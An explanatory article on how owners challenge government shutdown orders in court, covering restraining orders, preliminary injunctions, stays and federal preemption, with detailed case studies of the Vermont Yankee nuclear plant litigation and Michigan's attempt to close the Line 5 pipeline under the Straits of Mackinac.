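# Court challenges and federal preemption against government orders to close dangerous facilities

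## How a closure order is made and how a court can stop it

A shutdown order is a binding government demand that a facility or system stop operating. Governments have issued such orders against reactors, pipelines, mines, drilling rigs and aircraft, usually because officials judged the activity too dangerous to continue. The owner often goes to court, where it may argue that the order is unlawful or that a higher level of government has sole authority over the subject. A court's examination of whether a government act was lawful, called judicial review, can take months or years, so it matters a great deal whether the facility can operate in the meantime. The issue now extends to artificial intelligence. In June 2026, a federal directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

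Most of the cases that follow are American, so the rules below are mainly those of the US federal courts.

### Who can order a closure

A legislature can close a facility by statute or refuse a permission the facility needs, as Vermont's legislature tried to do with the Vermont Yankee nuclear reactor. An executive official, such as a governor or a cabinet secretary, can revoke a permit or issue a directive under powers the law already gives the office. An agency can act under the statutes it administers, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in March 2019, when it barred the Boeing 737 MAX from service "effective immediately" after two crashes, before any finding of cause. A court can order a halt when a regulator or a private party asks for one.

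The grounds on which an owner can challenge a closure order depend on who issued it. A legislature passing a general law does not have to hold a hearing for each business or explain its decision, so the owner has to argue that the law is unconstitutional. Officials and agencies have only the powers that the law gives them, so an owner can argue that their order exceeds those powers. Federal courts will also set aside an agency decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if it lacks adequate reasons or evidence.

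### Orders that need a court and orders that bind at once

A federal workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory. According to Perez, the inspector may only inform the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek relief. The Secretary must then ask a federal district court for an order. Under the statute, the court must allow the closure to happen in a "safe and orderly manner", because abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release the order is meant to prevent.

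The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without going to court. It issued an emergency order, which is an administrative order that takes effect at once, with any hearing or court review afterwards. Perez finds such powers in almost every field of regulation, from rail to export control. The Clean Air Act falls between requiring a court order and letting the regulator act alone. The environmental regulator may sue to stop dangerous pollution, and where a suit is not practicable it may issue its own order, which binds for up to sixty days.

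Whether a regulator must sue to close a facility or can order the closure itself determines who bears the burden of delay. In a hypothetical case, inspectors believe that the chlorine tanks at a chemical plant beside a town of 4,000 people are corroded. Closure would cost the owner $400,000 a day, the chance of a serious release is one in a thousand on each day the plant runs, and a court needs 90 days to reach a decision. If the regulator must sue first, the plant keeps running and the owner loses nothing, but the town faces a cumulative risk of about 9 percent (1 − 0.999⁹⁰). If the regulator can issue an emergency order, the town avoids that risk from the first day, but the owner loses $36 million, even if the judge eventually finds the tanks sound. The owner therefore has reason to prolong the case while the plant is running and to seek a quick hearing if it is shut.

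A legislature can shift this burden from one side to the other without changing the grounds for the order. Congress did so in immigration law in 1996, as the Supreme Court described in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Before then, a person who asked a court to review a deportation order normally received an automatic stay, which suspended the order during the challenge. Under the 1996 statute, filing a petition no longer stops the removal unless a court specifically orders it. The statute also let courts continue hearing a case after the person had left the country, which the old law had forbidden, so a court could at least partly remedy a removal carried out before its ruling.

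### Restraining orders and preliminary injunctions

A party harmed by waiting can ask the court for temporary protection. Goldberg (2025) stresses in *Temporary Blocks* that such protection is the exception, because courts ordinarily decide on remedies only after both sides have presented their evidence and arguments.

The quickest form of injunction is a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within hours or days to keep things as they are until a hearing. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these orders in federal court. A judge may issue one without hearing the other side, but must state specific facts showing why the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not undo. The order lasts no more than 14 days unless both sides agree to extend it or there is good cause to do so. Judges schedule hearings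 around this limit. When Hampton Dellinger sued to keep his post as head of a federal watchdog office, the judge issued a restraining order on February 12, 2025 and set the next hearing for February 26, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

At that next hearing the applicant asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or requires conduct until the case is decided. A judge can grant one only after the opposing party has had a chance to oppose it, sometimes at a hearing that Goldberg compares to a mini trial. An injunction can last for months or years, and the losing side can appeal it immediately, which is less common with a restraining order. An applicant who wins a restraining order may still be refused an injunction. Goldberg mentions a 2025 case in which a court granted a restraining order to staff of the US foreign-aid agency, extended it, and then refused the injunction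 after full argument.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court set out four requirements a plaintiff must meet to get a preliminary injunction. Environmental groups had sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California. They said that the sonar injured whales and dolphins, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first.

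The plaintiff must be likely to win the case. The judge predicts this from an incomplete record, and Goldberg notes that courts will ordinarily refuse relief to a plaintiff who fails this test. The Supreme Court did not need to make that prediction in *Winter*, because the Navy won on other factors.

Irreparable harm must also be likely. The appeals court had accepted a "possibility" of harm where the plaintiff's legal case was strong, and the Supreme Court called that too lenient. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have kept a sliding scale, which lets a very strong legal case make up for less certain harm. The majority also gave weight to the Navy's forty years of sonar training in the same waters, and noted that the case did not involve a new type of activity with completely unknown effects. That leaves some room to argue that courts should treat an activity with no track record differently.

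The judge then weighs the harm to each side, which courts call the balance of equities. The lower court had ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. The Navy's own limit was 200 yards, so the new zone covered more than a hundred times the area, and officers testified that a single interruption could waste several days of training. The Court weighed this against harm to an unknown number of animals that the plaintiffs studied and watched. It faulted the lower courts for failing to defer to the officers' predictions. A regulator defending a closure would want the same deference for its engineers, but the Court tied its reasoning to military judgment, so the argument may not apply.

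Finally, the injunction must serve the public interest. In *Winter*, this test was largely the same as the balance of equities because the Navy's interest was national defense, and the Court did not think it was a close question.

The Court added that the plaintiffs could not have stopped the sonar even by winning the case. The law they relied on required the Navy to write an impact statement, and a judge could order it to do that while the training continued. Similarly, if an owner shows only that a closure order lacks an explanation, a judge may leave the plant shut and tell the agency to supply one.

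The dates in *Winter* also show how important temporary relief can be. The Navy had planned 14 exercises through January 2009, and most of that activity was over by the time the Supreme Court ruled on the preliminary injunction in November 2008.

### Stays pending appeal

A stay is a court's suspension of an order or judgment while someone challenges it. The Court in *Nken* distinguished a stay from an injunction because an injunction tells a person what to do, while a stay suspends the legal authority on which someone would otherwise act. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought a stay was a kind of injunction. The two can have the same practical effect for the owner of a closed plant.

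An owner can ask an appeals court to stay an agency's shutdown order while the court reviews it. If a trial judge has blocked the order, the government can ask a higher court to stay the injunction, which would put the order back into force. In *Winter*, the Navy won a stay of the trial judge's original ban on sonar, and the appeals court later sent the ban back to be narrowed.

Under *Nken*, an applicant for a stay must make a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, and must show that it will suffer irreparable injury without the stay. The Court called these two factors the most critical. A chance of success that is merely "better than negligible" is not enough, nor is a possibility of injury. Justice Kennedy added in a separate opinion that a very strong showing on one factor cannot excuse a failure on the other. If the applicant satisfies both, the court then considers the harm a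 stay would do to the other parties and to the public interest, which merge into one consideration when the government is the opponent. Even an applicant facing irreparable injury has no right to a stay.

Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian seeking asylum, was fighting deportation. The Court said deportation is a serious burden but not automatically irreparable, because someone who wins their case from abroad can return and recover their former status. By the same logic, an owner who can restart a plant after winning has a weaker claim to a stay than one whose equipment or business would not survive the closure.

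### The factors applied to the chemical plant

Suppose the regulator has closed the chlorine plant by emergency order, under a statute that allows closure for an "imminent danger". Inspectors tested two of the six tanks and found both corroded. The owner sues and asks for a preliminary injunction.

On the merits, the owner's best argument is that the regulator has no evidence about the other four tanks. The owner will probably lose on the two that inspectors tested. Irreparable harm is harder to prove than it may seem, because lost sales are a purely financial loss. But those losses may count as irreparable if the law gives the owner no way to recover them from the regulator. Goldberg describes a 2025 case in which a federal court treated unrecoverable costs that way. The owner may also argue that it will go bankrupt before trial, but after *Winter* it would need financial accounts showing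 that this is likely.

In balancing the equities, the court weighs the $400,000 a day that closure costs against a daily one-in-a-thousand chance of a release near 4,000 people. On those figures, closure costs less if a release would do more than $400 million of damage. A judge is unlikely to decide on that calculation alone, and the two sides would dispute every number in it. The public interest mostly lies in the town's safety, unless the plant also supplies something the public needs, such as the chlorine that disinfects the region's drinking water.

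A judge might well leave the order in force for the two corroded tanks and suspend it for the other four, provided the owner has them inspected within a week. If the regulator then persuades an appeals court to stay that injunction, a plant that partly reopened on Monday could be fully shut again on Friday.

### Preemption and the other grounds of attack

Under all of these tests, the court considers whether the owner is likely to win, so the owner needs a legal ground for challenging the order. The broadest ground against a state's order is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Preemption does not help against a federal order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into several kinds.

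Express preemption is preemption stated in the words of a federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars state laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services.

Field preemption applies when federal law occupies a whole subject, even if no federal rule conflicts with the state's. Locomotive equipment and nuclear safety are two such fields. A state therefore cannot require a particular device on locomotives, even if federal rules never mention that device.

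Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If a federal rule required the chlorine plant's relief valves to open at one pressure and a state rule required another, no valve could satisfy both, and the federal rule would prevail.

The categories overlap. A statute with an express clause can still displace state laws that the clause does not cover, as the Supreme Court held in a case about car safety. Many statutes contain a savings clause, which protects certain state laws from preemption. In every category, courts say they look for Congress's purpose, and they have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional power to protect health and safety. That presumption would help a state defend a closure order. However, the Congressional Research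 Service reports that the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and has declined to apply it to maritime commerce, where the federal government has long been active.

The other main grounds are these:

- The official or agency had no statutory authority, because no law gave it the power to close this kind of facility.
- The agency gave inadequate reasons, the ground on which, as Perez recounts, a federal court blocked the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.
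- The government gave the owner no hearing, although in a real emergency a prompt hearing after the closure may be enough.
- The order restricts free speech, an argument that suits a publisher or a social-media company much better than a chemical plant.
- The closure takes private property without compensation, a claim that usually leads to payment and leaves the facility shut.

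## Vermont Yankee, 2005–2014: a state legislature against federal nuclear law

Vermont Yankee was a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. It opened in 1972 under a federal license that ran to March 21, 2012, and it produced about a third of the electricity that Vermont used. Entergy, a power company based in New Orleans, bought the plant in 2002 for $180 million. Over the next four years, the Vermont legislature changed the law so that the plant would have to close when that license expired unless legislators voted to keep it open. Entergy sued, and the courts struck down the changes because legislators had made them out of concern about radiation, a subject that Congress had reserved to the federal government. The fullest account is *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont.

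### Closure by inaction

A reactor in Vermont needed both a federal license and a state permit called a certificate of public good. The three-member Vermont Public Service Board granted these certificates. It worked much like a court, holding hearings and making findings of fact, and the losing side could appeal to the Vermont Supreme Court. State law also kept an existing certificate in effect until the Board ruled on a renewal application, so an owner could not lose its permit merely because the Board was slow.

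The first change arose from a need for more spent fuel storage. In 2003 Entergy asked to raise the reactor's output by 20 percent, which would produce more spent fuel. Spent fuel rods cool in a deep pool for at least five years before the owner can move them into dry casks, which are sealed metal cylinders on a concrete pad. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already approved Entergy's cask storage. But a 1977 Vermont statute required the legislature's approval for new nuclear waste facilities, and a 1979 exemption named only the plant's previous owner. The state attorney general's office advised that the exemption had not passed to Entergy.

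Entergy proposed a bill to extend the exemption to whoever owned the site. Legislators instead passed Act 74 in June 2005, which let the Board approve storage for spent fuel from the reactor's operation up to March 21, 2012. Storing fuel from any later operation required an affirmative vote of the legislature. Without that vote, the reactor would have nowhere to put its newly spent fuel and would have to stop.

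On January 25, 2006, Entergy asked the NRC for a license to run the plant until 2032. A week later legislators began work on the bill that became Act 160, which they passed in May. The act barred the Board from granting a certificate for operation after March 2012 until the legislature had approved continued operation as a whole, not just fuel storage.

Together the two Acts let legislators close the plant by doing nothing. Under Act 160, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont described it, if the legislature failed to pass an approval for any reason, Entergy's application would stay pending while its certificate expired. Nobody could appeal that outcome. When the Board refuses a certificate, a court can review its findings and legal reasoning, but a legislature that lets a bill die issues no findings, and the Supreme Court has said that a failure to pass a special law is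 unreviewable.

### The vote, the lawsuit and the refused injunction

In January 2010 Entergy disclosed that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was leaking from the plant. The Vermont Senate was then considering a bill to approve twenty more years of operation, and in February it voted 26 to 4 against advancing the bill. The NRC later concluded that the leak had not harmed public health, and a consultant for the state found that it did not affect the plant's reliability.

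On March 21, 2011, the NRC renewed the federal license for another 20 years, though state law allowed Entergy to run the reactor for only one more. Entergy sued on April 18, 2011, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Vermont from enforcing the Acts.

Judge J. Garvan Murtha refused the injunction in July, for reasons given in the State of Vermont's *Special Appendix* (2012), which collects the trial court's orders. Entergy had told him that it must order new fuel within days and refuel in October. The fuel would cost $60 million to $65 million and the outage another $35 million, much of which Entergy would lose if the plant closed in March 2012. Nine operators and instructors had also resigned in about seven months, six of them citing uncertainty about the license. Entergy added that it was struggling to sell power for delivery after March.

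Murtha accepted that refueling was a hard business decision, but he did not think a preliminary injunction would make it much easier. If Entergy refueled and won the case, it would use the fuel. If it lost the case, valid laws would have caused its financial loss, and courts do not treat that as an injury. Vermont also could not close the plant before March, so there was nothing for an injunction to stop in July. Entergy's chief nuclear officer testified that an injunction would give the company some comfort but would not remove its anxiety about the final result. He also acknowledged that Entergy had not said it would decline to refuel without an injunction. Instead of granting one, Murtha moved the trial up to September 12, eight weeks away.

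Entergy refueled that fall. The denial of a preliminary injunction did the company little harm because the Acts had set a closing date years in advance, so the court had time to reach a final decision before the plant had to close. If the state had ordered the plant to stop in July, Murtha could not have responded to the injunction request by setting an early trial date.

After a three-day trial, Murtha held on January 19, 2012, that federal law preempted Act 160 and the sentence in Act 74 that required a legislative vote on storage. He permanently barred the state from using either to close the plant. This time he found irreparable harm, because closure was now near. The Eleventh Amendment largely protects states from damages suits in federal court, so Entergy could never have recovered its lost revenue.

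The attorney general then argued that another subsection of Act 74 still gave the Board a say over fuel storage after March 21. On March 19, Murtha barred the state from relying on that subsection during the appeal. The attorney general also told the court that the plant could keep running under its existing certificate while the Board considered Entergy's renewal application.

Vermont Yankee therefore kept running past its closing date and throughout the litigation, apart from ordinary outages. The Second Circuit upheld the preemption ruling on August 14, 2013, almost seventeen months after the Acts would have shut the plant. By contrast, the 737 MAX operators' aircraft stayed grounded while they waited for a decision.

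### The preemption argument

The argument that defeated Vermont starts with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies but gave a federal commission exclusive authority over the licensing and handling of nuclear materials. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court concluded that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers expressly given to the states. Under this doctrine, called field preemption, a state cannot set its own safety rules for a reactor, or decide that a reactor is too dangerous to run when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided that it is safe enough.

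The states kept authority over the economics of nuclear power. Savings clauses in the Atomic Energy Act preserve their authority over its generation and sale, and over regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A state can therefore decide how much electricity it needs, what kinds of plant should supply it, where plants may be built and what customers pay.

California won *Pacific Gas* on economic grounds. It had banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. A committee report for the California legislature explained that storage space would fill up without one, which could lead to unpredictable costs or force reactors to shut down. The Supreme Court accepted that as an economic reason and let the ban stand, but said that a ban "grounded in safety concerns" would have been preempted.

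Whether a state may ban reactors can therefore depend on its reasons, so the court had to decide why Vermont had passed its two Acts. Vermont wanted the judges to apply a test like the lenient one they use for ordinary economic laws, which almost any plausible reason satisfies. The Second Circuit refused, reasoning that legislators could then escape federal law by publishing a report with an acceptable purpose in it. To determine whether radiological safety was the primary purpose, the judges examined the text of the Acts, whether closing the plant would actually serve the purposes the state gave, and what legislators had said. They put the burden of proof on Entergy and said Murtha had been wrong to shift part of it to the state.

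The focus on motive is the weakest part of the argument. In *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court itself called the search for legislative motive "often an unsatisfactory venture". In *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), it declined to say whether the remarks about purpose in *Pacific Gas* were binding. The Second Circuit acknowledged both points, and also that *Pacific Gas* left unclear how far a safety motive must outweigh the lawful ones, but it thought Vermont's record would fail under any standard.

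The court therefore held Act 160 and two provisions of Act 74 void on their face, meaning in every possible application. Judges usually prefer to see how officials apply a law before they go that far. One reason the court reviewed these statutes immediately was that the legislature could close the plant by not voting, and judges would have no later chance to review that inaction.

### The evidence of motive

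Vermont's part-time legislature does not normally transcribe its committee hearings, and the recordings often don't identify who is speaking. The state argued that much of the legislative history was missing. The appeals court replied that poor record-keeping does not protect a law from scrutiny, and it relied on Murtha's review of many hours of tape.

The tapes damaged the state's case. In the first hearings on Act 160, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee learned that the state could not regulate radiation safety and said, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another committee member worried that federal authorities would overturn the law because it was based on safety, then said that safety would be its only basis. While a House committee worked on Act 74, one member told another that they could speak only about "economics and aesthetics". An official from the Department of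 Public Service, which represents the public in energy matters, suggested that a legislator present his question as an aesthetic one. At the end, a representative praised the committee for findings that had been "emasculated and sanitized" and no longer mentioned high-level nuclear waste.

The court also considered a 2005 memorandum, incorporated into Act 74, in which Entergy accepted rules on cask spacing, temperature and radiation monitoring, and a flood study more extensive than the one the NRC required. A Department official had told legislators that it was better to put anything touching on radiological safety in a memorandum than in the bill. The court also held the timing of Act 160, a week after Entergy's application to the NRC, against the state.

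A third law, Act 189 of 2008, ordered an engineering audit of the plant. Entergy's challenge to it was moot because the audit was complete before trial. During the hearings on that law, an official gave legislators a handout titled "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't". The judges mentioned the handout but treated it cautiously, since it came two years after Act 160. They also did not rely on the 2010 Senate debate in reaching their conclusion, although the Senate's vote left the plant without permission to run.

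The few dozen remarks persuaded the court because the people drafting and steering the bills talked this way so consistently, across two different bills and in both chambers. The court recognized that many of the 180 legislators probably had lawful concerns too, and that one legislator's motive is not necessarily another's.

### Vermont's stated reasons

Vermont said it wanted a more diverse power supply with more renewable energy, and argued that closing a large nuclear plant would make room in the market for alternatives. The Second Circuit answered that Vermont Yankee was a merchant generator, a plant that sells its power on the open wholesale market. Vermont's utilities bought two thirds of the state's electricity elsewhere and could do the same for the rest. The state could order them to buy renewable power or build renewable plants without closing Vermont Yankee. It had also recently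 allowed them to buy power from Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

The court's answer is convincing about what Vermont consumes but less so about what developers build there. A state might reasonably think a dominant plant discourages new ones nearby, and Vermont had testimony to that effect from a former state planning official.

The state also said it was looking for cheaper power. In *Pacific Gas* that kind of argument had worked because, in the 1970s, one regulated utility typically generated a region's electricity and sold it to households that had no other supplier, so customers paid if the utility's waste costs rose. By the 2000s a Vermont utility that disliked Vermont Yankee's price could buy from another generator. The Board had in fact found in 2006 that replacement power would probably cost more, and estimated that the plant's cheap power would save Vermont customers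 about $61 million between 2008 and 2012.

Vermont's final economic concern was that Entergy might become insolvent or abandon the plant, leaving the state with the bill for dismantling the reactor. The court gave this little weight because NRC rules require owners to set money aside for decommissioning and to report on the fund. It said in a footnote that merchant status defeats only the economic arguments Vermont offered on this record, not every economic argument a state could make.

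Vermont's fallback argument was that the Acts were only procedural, since they moved a decision from the Board to the legislature and imposed no safety standard. The judges agreed that such a transfer is not preempted in itself, but in light of the tapes, they saw it as a way to close the plant for safety reasons without defending the decision in court. They told Vermont to take its safety concerns to the NRC, which holds hearings on licensing decisions for people whose interests are affected. A federal appeals court can review the NRC's final orders.

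### Judge Carney's reluctant agreement

Susan Carney, one of the three judges, agreed in a concurrence that *Pacific Gas* required the court to strike down the Acts, but she doubted that Congress had intended that result (Carney, 2013).

Carney distinguished between two sorts of state law. Some laws tell a reactor's owner how to run it safely, for example by requiring a particular backup generator. She had no doubt that Congress meant to forbid states from passing these, and she thought the cask rules in the 2005 memorandum were clearly preempted. Other laws concern whether to have a reactor at all, either when a company wants to build one or when an existing license runs out. The Atomic Energy Act does not force any state to accept a reactor, and an NRC report on Vermont Yankee had said that state regulators and the owner would ultimately decide whether the plant kept running. In her view,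 most of Acts 74 and 160 were of this second sort. They changed who would make that decision and required nothing of the plant's engineers.

She also noted that the parties had found no case in which the Supreme Court had used the Atomic Energy Act to strike down a state statute or a damages award. In her view, Vermont's laws failed more because of the phrase "grounded in safety concerns" than because of the text of the Act or the outcome of any Supreme Court case.

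Carney's practical objection may be the more important one for other states. She did not see how any legislature could consider a nuclear plant without thinking about safety, and she warned that a test focused on motive gives states an "irresistible incentive" to hide what they think. Vermont's legislators had already been advised to hide their safety concerns, but they did it poorly. A legislature that kept those concerns out of the record could pass the same law and have a much better chance of keeping it. The majority's check on whether a law actually serves its stated purpose guards against this to some extent, but only where the economic reasons are as weak as the court found Vermont's to be.

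### Entergy's promise not to plead preemption

Vermont believed that Entergy had signed away its right to make this argument. To win approval for the purchase in 2002, Entergy had agreed in a memorandum of understanding that the Board could grant or refuse permission to operate after March 2012. It had also waived any claim that federal law preempted "the jurisdiction of the Board" to do so.

Murtha read the promise narrowly. Entergy had agreed to let the Board decide. Its lawsuit challenged two later statutes that gave the decision to the legislature, and did not dispute the Board's power. When Entergy made its investment, Vermont offered it a process with hearings, findings and an appeal. The legislature then replaced that process with one that had none of these. According to the orders in the State of Vermont's appendix, Entergy also did not give up all right to sue, or concede that the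 state could regulate radiation, in making the promise.

The state's related defenses failed for similar reasons. Entergy's statements in 2002 were true when it made them, so it had not misled anyone. It had also not waited too long to sue, because until the NRC renewed the federal license in March 2011, the plant might have had to close anyway, which would have made a lawsuit pointless. Murtha added that Entergy had reason to hold back because the state had made clear that it would refuse other certificates Entergy wanted if the company sued.

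Both courts left open whether a broader promise would have worked. Murtha doubted that a company could, by contract, give a state authority that Congress had kept for the federal government. The Second Circuit used the waivers only as evidence that Vermont knew its plan was legally weak. But in a footnote it quoted another appeals court's 2006 statement, in a dispute between Seattle and a pipeline company, that preemption is a power of the federal government and not a right that a private party can give up. If that is correct, a state cannot protect its power to close a facility by making the owner promise not to contest it. The point is even clearer for pipelines, because Congress wrote the preemption of state safety rules into the statute, as the dispute over the Line 5 pipeline illustrates.

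### The claim about cheap power

Entergy's other successful argument at trial concerned price. Under its 2001 contract, Vermont's utilities bought power from the plant at favorable rates until 2012, and state officials wanted a similar contract afterward. In 2009 the Department told the Board that it should not issue a certificate until Entergy had offered all Vermont utilities a satisfactory contract. Two legislative leaders wrote to Entergy twice that year that the legislature would find it very difficult to act without such a contract. One of them was Peter Shumlin, who as governor became the first named defendant.

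Murtha held that this violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. The rule prevents a state from discriminating against other states' residents or unduly burdening interstate trade. He barred Vermont from making the plant's operation depend on a below-market contract.

The Second Circuit reversed Murtha on this point. No contract existed, so nobody could say how it would affect buyers in other states. In the New Hampshire case Murtha had relied on, the state had stopped a power company from exporting electricity. Vermont had sought a good price for its own utilities, but the record did not show that it wanted to prevent others from negotiating one. The court held that the claim was unripe, meaning it came too early for a judge to decide, but warned that some contracts of this kind would be unlawful. It also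 found unripe Entergy's separate argument that federal law on wholesale electricity rates preempted Vermont's demand, since Entergy should first take any such contract to the federal energy regulator.

This victory was on timing, but it meant that the state would not have to pay Entergy's legal expenses, according to VermontBiz's *State loses appeal on right to close Vermont Yankee*. Entergy had brought the commerce claim under a civil rights statute that allows winning plaintiffs to recover their fees.

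The price negotiations also complicate the finding about motive. A state that will let a reactor run in return for cheap electricity does not seem to regard it as intolerably dangerous. During the 2006 hearings on Act 160, one House member said there was no reason for the plant to operate in the region if Vermonters did not get enough power at a good enough price. The majority said little about such remarks in its account of the Act's legislative record, and Carney regretted that the safety talk had overshadowed the legislature's attempt to deal with economic issues. It is hard to judge from excerpts of the tapes whether she or the majority better understood what legislators mainly wanted.

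### Whether the inquiry into motive has survived

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining since the early 1980s, and a company that wanted to mine a large deposit there sued. Federal law leaves conventional mining on private land to the states, but the NRC regulates the milling of the ore and the storage of the radioactive waste that follow. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared those later steps.

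The Court upheld the mining ban six to three, with no majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to examine the legislature's motives. He thought such inquiries intrude on state legislatures and encourage secrecy, which is close to Carney's complaint. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed that the ban was valid because mining lay outside the NRC's authority, but they did not join his wider criticism of motive inquiries. Chief Justice Roberts and two others dissented because they would not have let a state use its power over mining to regulate nuclear safety indirectly.

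Vermont would probably still have lost. Its Acts stopped a reactor from operating, which is central to the NRC's authority, while Virginia's ban covered an activity the NRC does not regulate. The Court did not overrule *Pacific Gas*, but six justices upheld a state law without asking whether fear of radiation lay behind it. A state in Vermont's position could argue that the decision to give up a reactor when its license expires also falls outside the federal field, as Carney was inclined to think.

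A 2025 ruling suggests that motive matters less when a state law deals directly with radioactive material. A 2023 New York law banned discharging radioactive substances into the Hudson River during the decommissioning of a nuclear plant. It was aimed at Indian Point, north of New York City, which had closed in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, planned to release treated water containing tritium and sued. New York argued that the law protected the economy of the river towns. In September 2025 a federal district judge held that the Atomic Energy Act preempted it. Carney would presumably have grouped this law with the backup generators, since it regulated what an owner did with radioactive water. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

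### The closure in 2014

After the 2013 appeal ruling, Vermont could lawfully refuse only through the Board, which could still deny Entergy's pending renewal application for reasons unrelated to radiation, subject to an appeal. Governor Shumlin stressed on the day of the ruling that the process was not over and that the Board still had a role, according to VermontBiz.

The Board never had to decide whether to force the plant to close. On August 27, 2013, thirteen days after winning the appeal, Entergy announced that it would shut Vermont Yankee at the end of the following year. It blamed low natural gas prices, which had lowered the wholesale price of electricity. It also cited the high cost of running a small single-reactor plant and a market design that it said undervalued such plants. In March 2014 the Board granted a certificate that expired at the end of the year. The reactor shut down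 permanently on December 29, 2014, with more than seventeen years left on its federal license.

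## Line 5 since 2020: a governor's order the pipeline's owner did not obey

Michigan's governor ordered Enbridge, the Canadian company that owns the Line 5 oil pipeline, to stop using the four miles of pipe that cross the Straits of Mackinac by May 12, 2021. Entergy had a judgment in its favor two months before Vermont Yankee's closing date, but Enbridge had no such ruling when its deadline came. It kept pumping, and no court decided whether the order could stand until December 2025, when Judge Robert Jonker of the federal district court in western Michigan ruled for the company. His opinion, published on FindLaw as *Enbridge Energy, Limited Partnership, et al. v. Gretchen Whitmer, et al*, gives the fullest history of the dispute.

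### Two old pipes under a shipping lane

Line 5 runs 645 miles from Superior, Wisconsin, through Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. It carries up to 540,000 barrels a day of crude oil and natural gas liquids, which refiners turn into propane and other fuels. According to Enbridge, it supplies 55 percent of Michigan's propane. At the Straits, the channel between Lake Michigan and Lake Huron, the oil passes through two 20-inch pipes that Enbridge's predecessor laid in 1953.

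In 2018 a tugboat accidentally dropped its anchor and dragged it across the bottom of the Straits, denting Line 5 in at least three places but not breaking it. In June 2020 the state learned that cables, anchors or other objects had hit both pipes, damaging the protective coating and one of the supports. Enbridge engineers had revealed in 2017 that they had known about gaps in the coating since 2014, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court rules for Michigan* (2026), an Associated Press story.

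The state's evidence consisted of near misses and damaged equipment. Grist's *The Supreme Court hears a Line 5 oil pipeline case* reports that Line 5 has leaked more than 30 times on land, spilling over a million gallons in total. The state, however, feared a first rupture in the Straits. Nobody in the litigation disputes how bad that could be. Jonker himself wrote that a spill in the Great Lakes would be an environmental catastrophe and that Michigan would suffer almost all of the damage.

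A court stopped the pipeline once, in June 2020, when Judge James Jamo of Ingham County granted a restraining order to Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel. She had sued Enbridge in state court in June 2019 to void its right to use the lakebed. Jamo let Enbridge restart the line after it met safety requirements.

### The notice of November 2020

Five months later, Governor Gretchen Whitmer and Dan Eichinger, the director of the state's Department of Natural Resources, sent Enbridge a notice requiring it to stop operating the Straits pipes within 180 days and then decommission them permanently. The officials relied on the state's ownership of the lakebed, which Enbridge was using under a 1953 easement (a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose). The notice revoked and terminated the easement on two grounds.

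One ground was the public trust doctrine, a common-law rule under which a state holds navigable waters in trust for public uses such as fishing and boating. The officials argued that Michigan could grant an interest in the lakebed only after formally finding that the grant would serve the trust or at least not harm it. They said nobody had made that finding in 1953, so the easement had been void from the beginning. They also argued that even a valid easement could not continue, because the risk of an anchor strike and an oil spill now unreasonably threatened the public's rights.

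The second ground was breach of contract. The easement had no end date, but the state could terminate it if Enbridge failed to correct a specified breach within 90 days of a written notice. The easement required the company to exercise the care of a reasonably prudent person, support the pipe at least every 75 feet, keep several layers of coating on it, and keep the radius of any bend at 2,050 feet or more. The officials accused Enbridge of violating all four requirements. Enbridge denies that the pipeline is unsafe and told the appeals court that it had corrected every breach, which Michigan disputes.

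The easement also let Michigan "immediately and completely shut down the pipe line" after a break or leak, until Enbridge had passed a two-hour pressure test. This was the closest thing the state had to an emergency power, but a dent did not trigger it.

### Why the deadline passed

Whitmer and Eichinger acted under property law and a contract, not a statutory emergency power like the FAA's. A landlord who says a tenant's rights have ended ordinarily has to go to court if the tenant disagrees and stays. Michigan sued the same month it sent the notice, asking a state judge to declare the easement invalid and forbid Enbridge from operating the pipes. Until a judge granted that request, there was no court order that Enbridge could be punished for disobeying.

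Enbridge also sued in federal court, seeking a ruling that federal law preempted the notice. Neither suit had produced a decision on the notice's validity by May 12, 2021. Over the next four years and seven months, no court suspended the notice or ordered Enbridge to comply with it. The company therefore got the practical benefit of an injunction without having to show irreparable harm or a likelihood of success. ABC News' *Whitmer rethinks Line 5 tunnel permits, ramps up shutdown pleas* (2026) describes Enbridge as having "defied" the state's orders for years.

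### Three lawsuits and the choice of court

A company sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, a step called removal. It generally has 30 days to do so, and the plaintiff can then ask the federal judge to send the case back. Much of the Line 5 litigation has been about these two steps.

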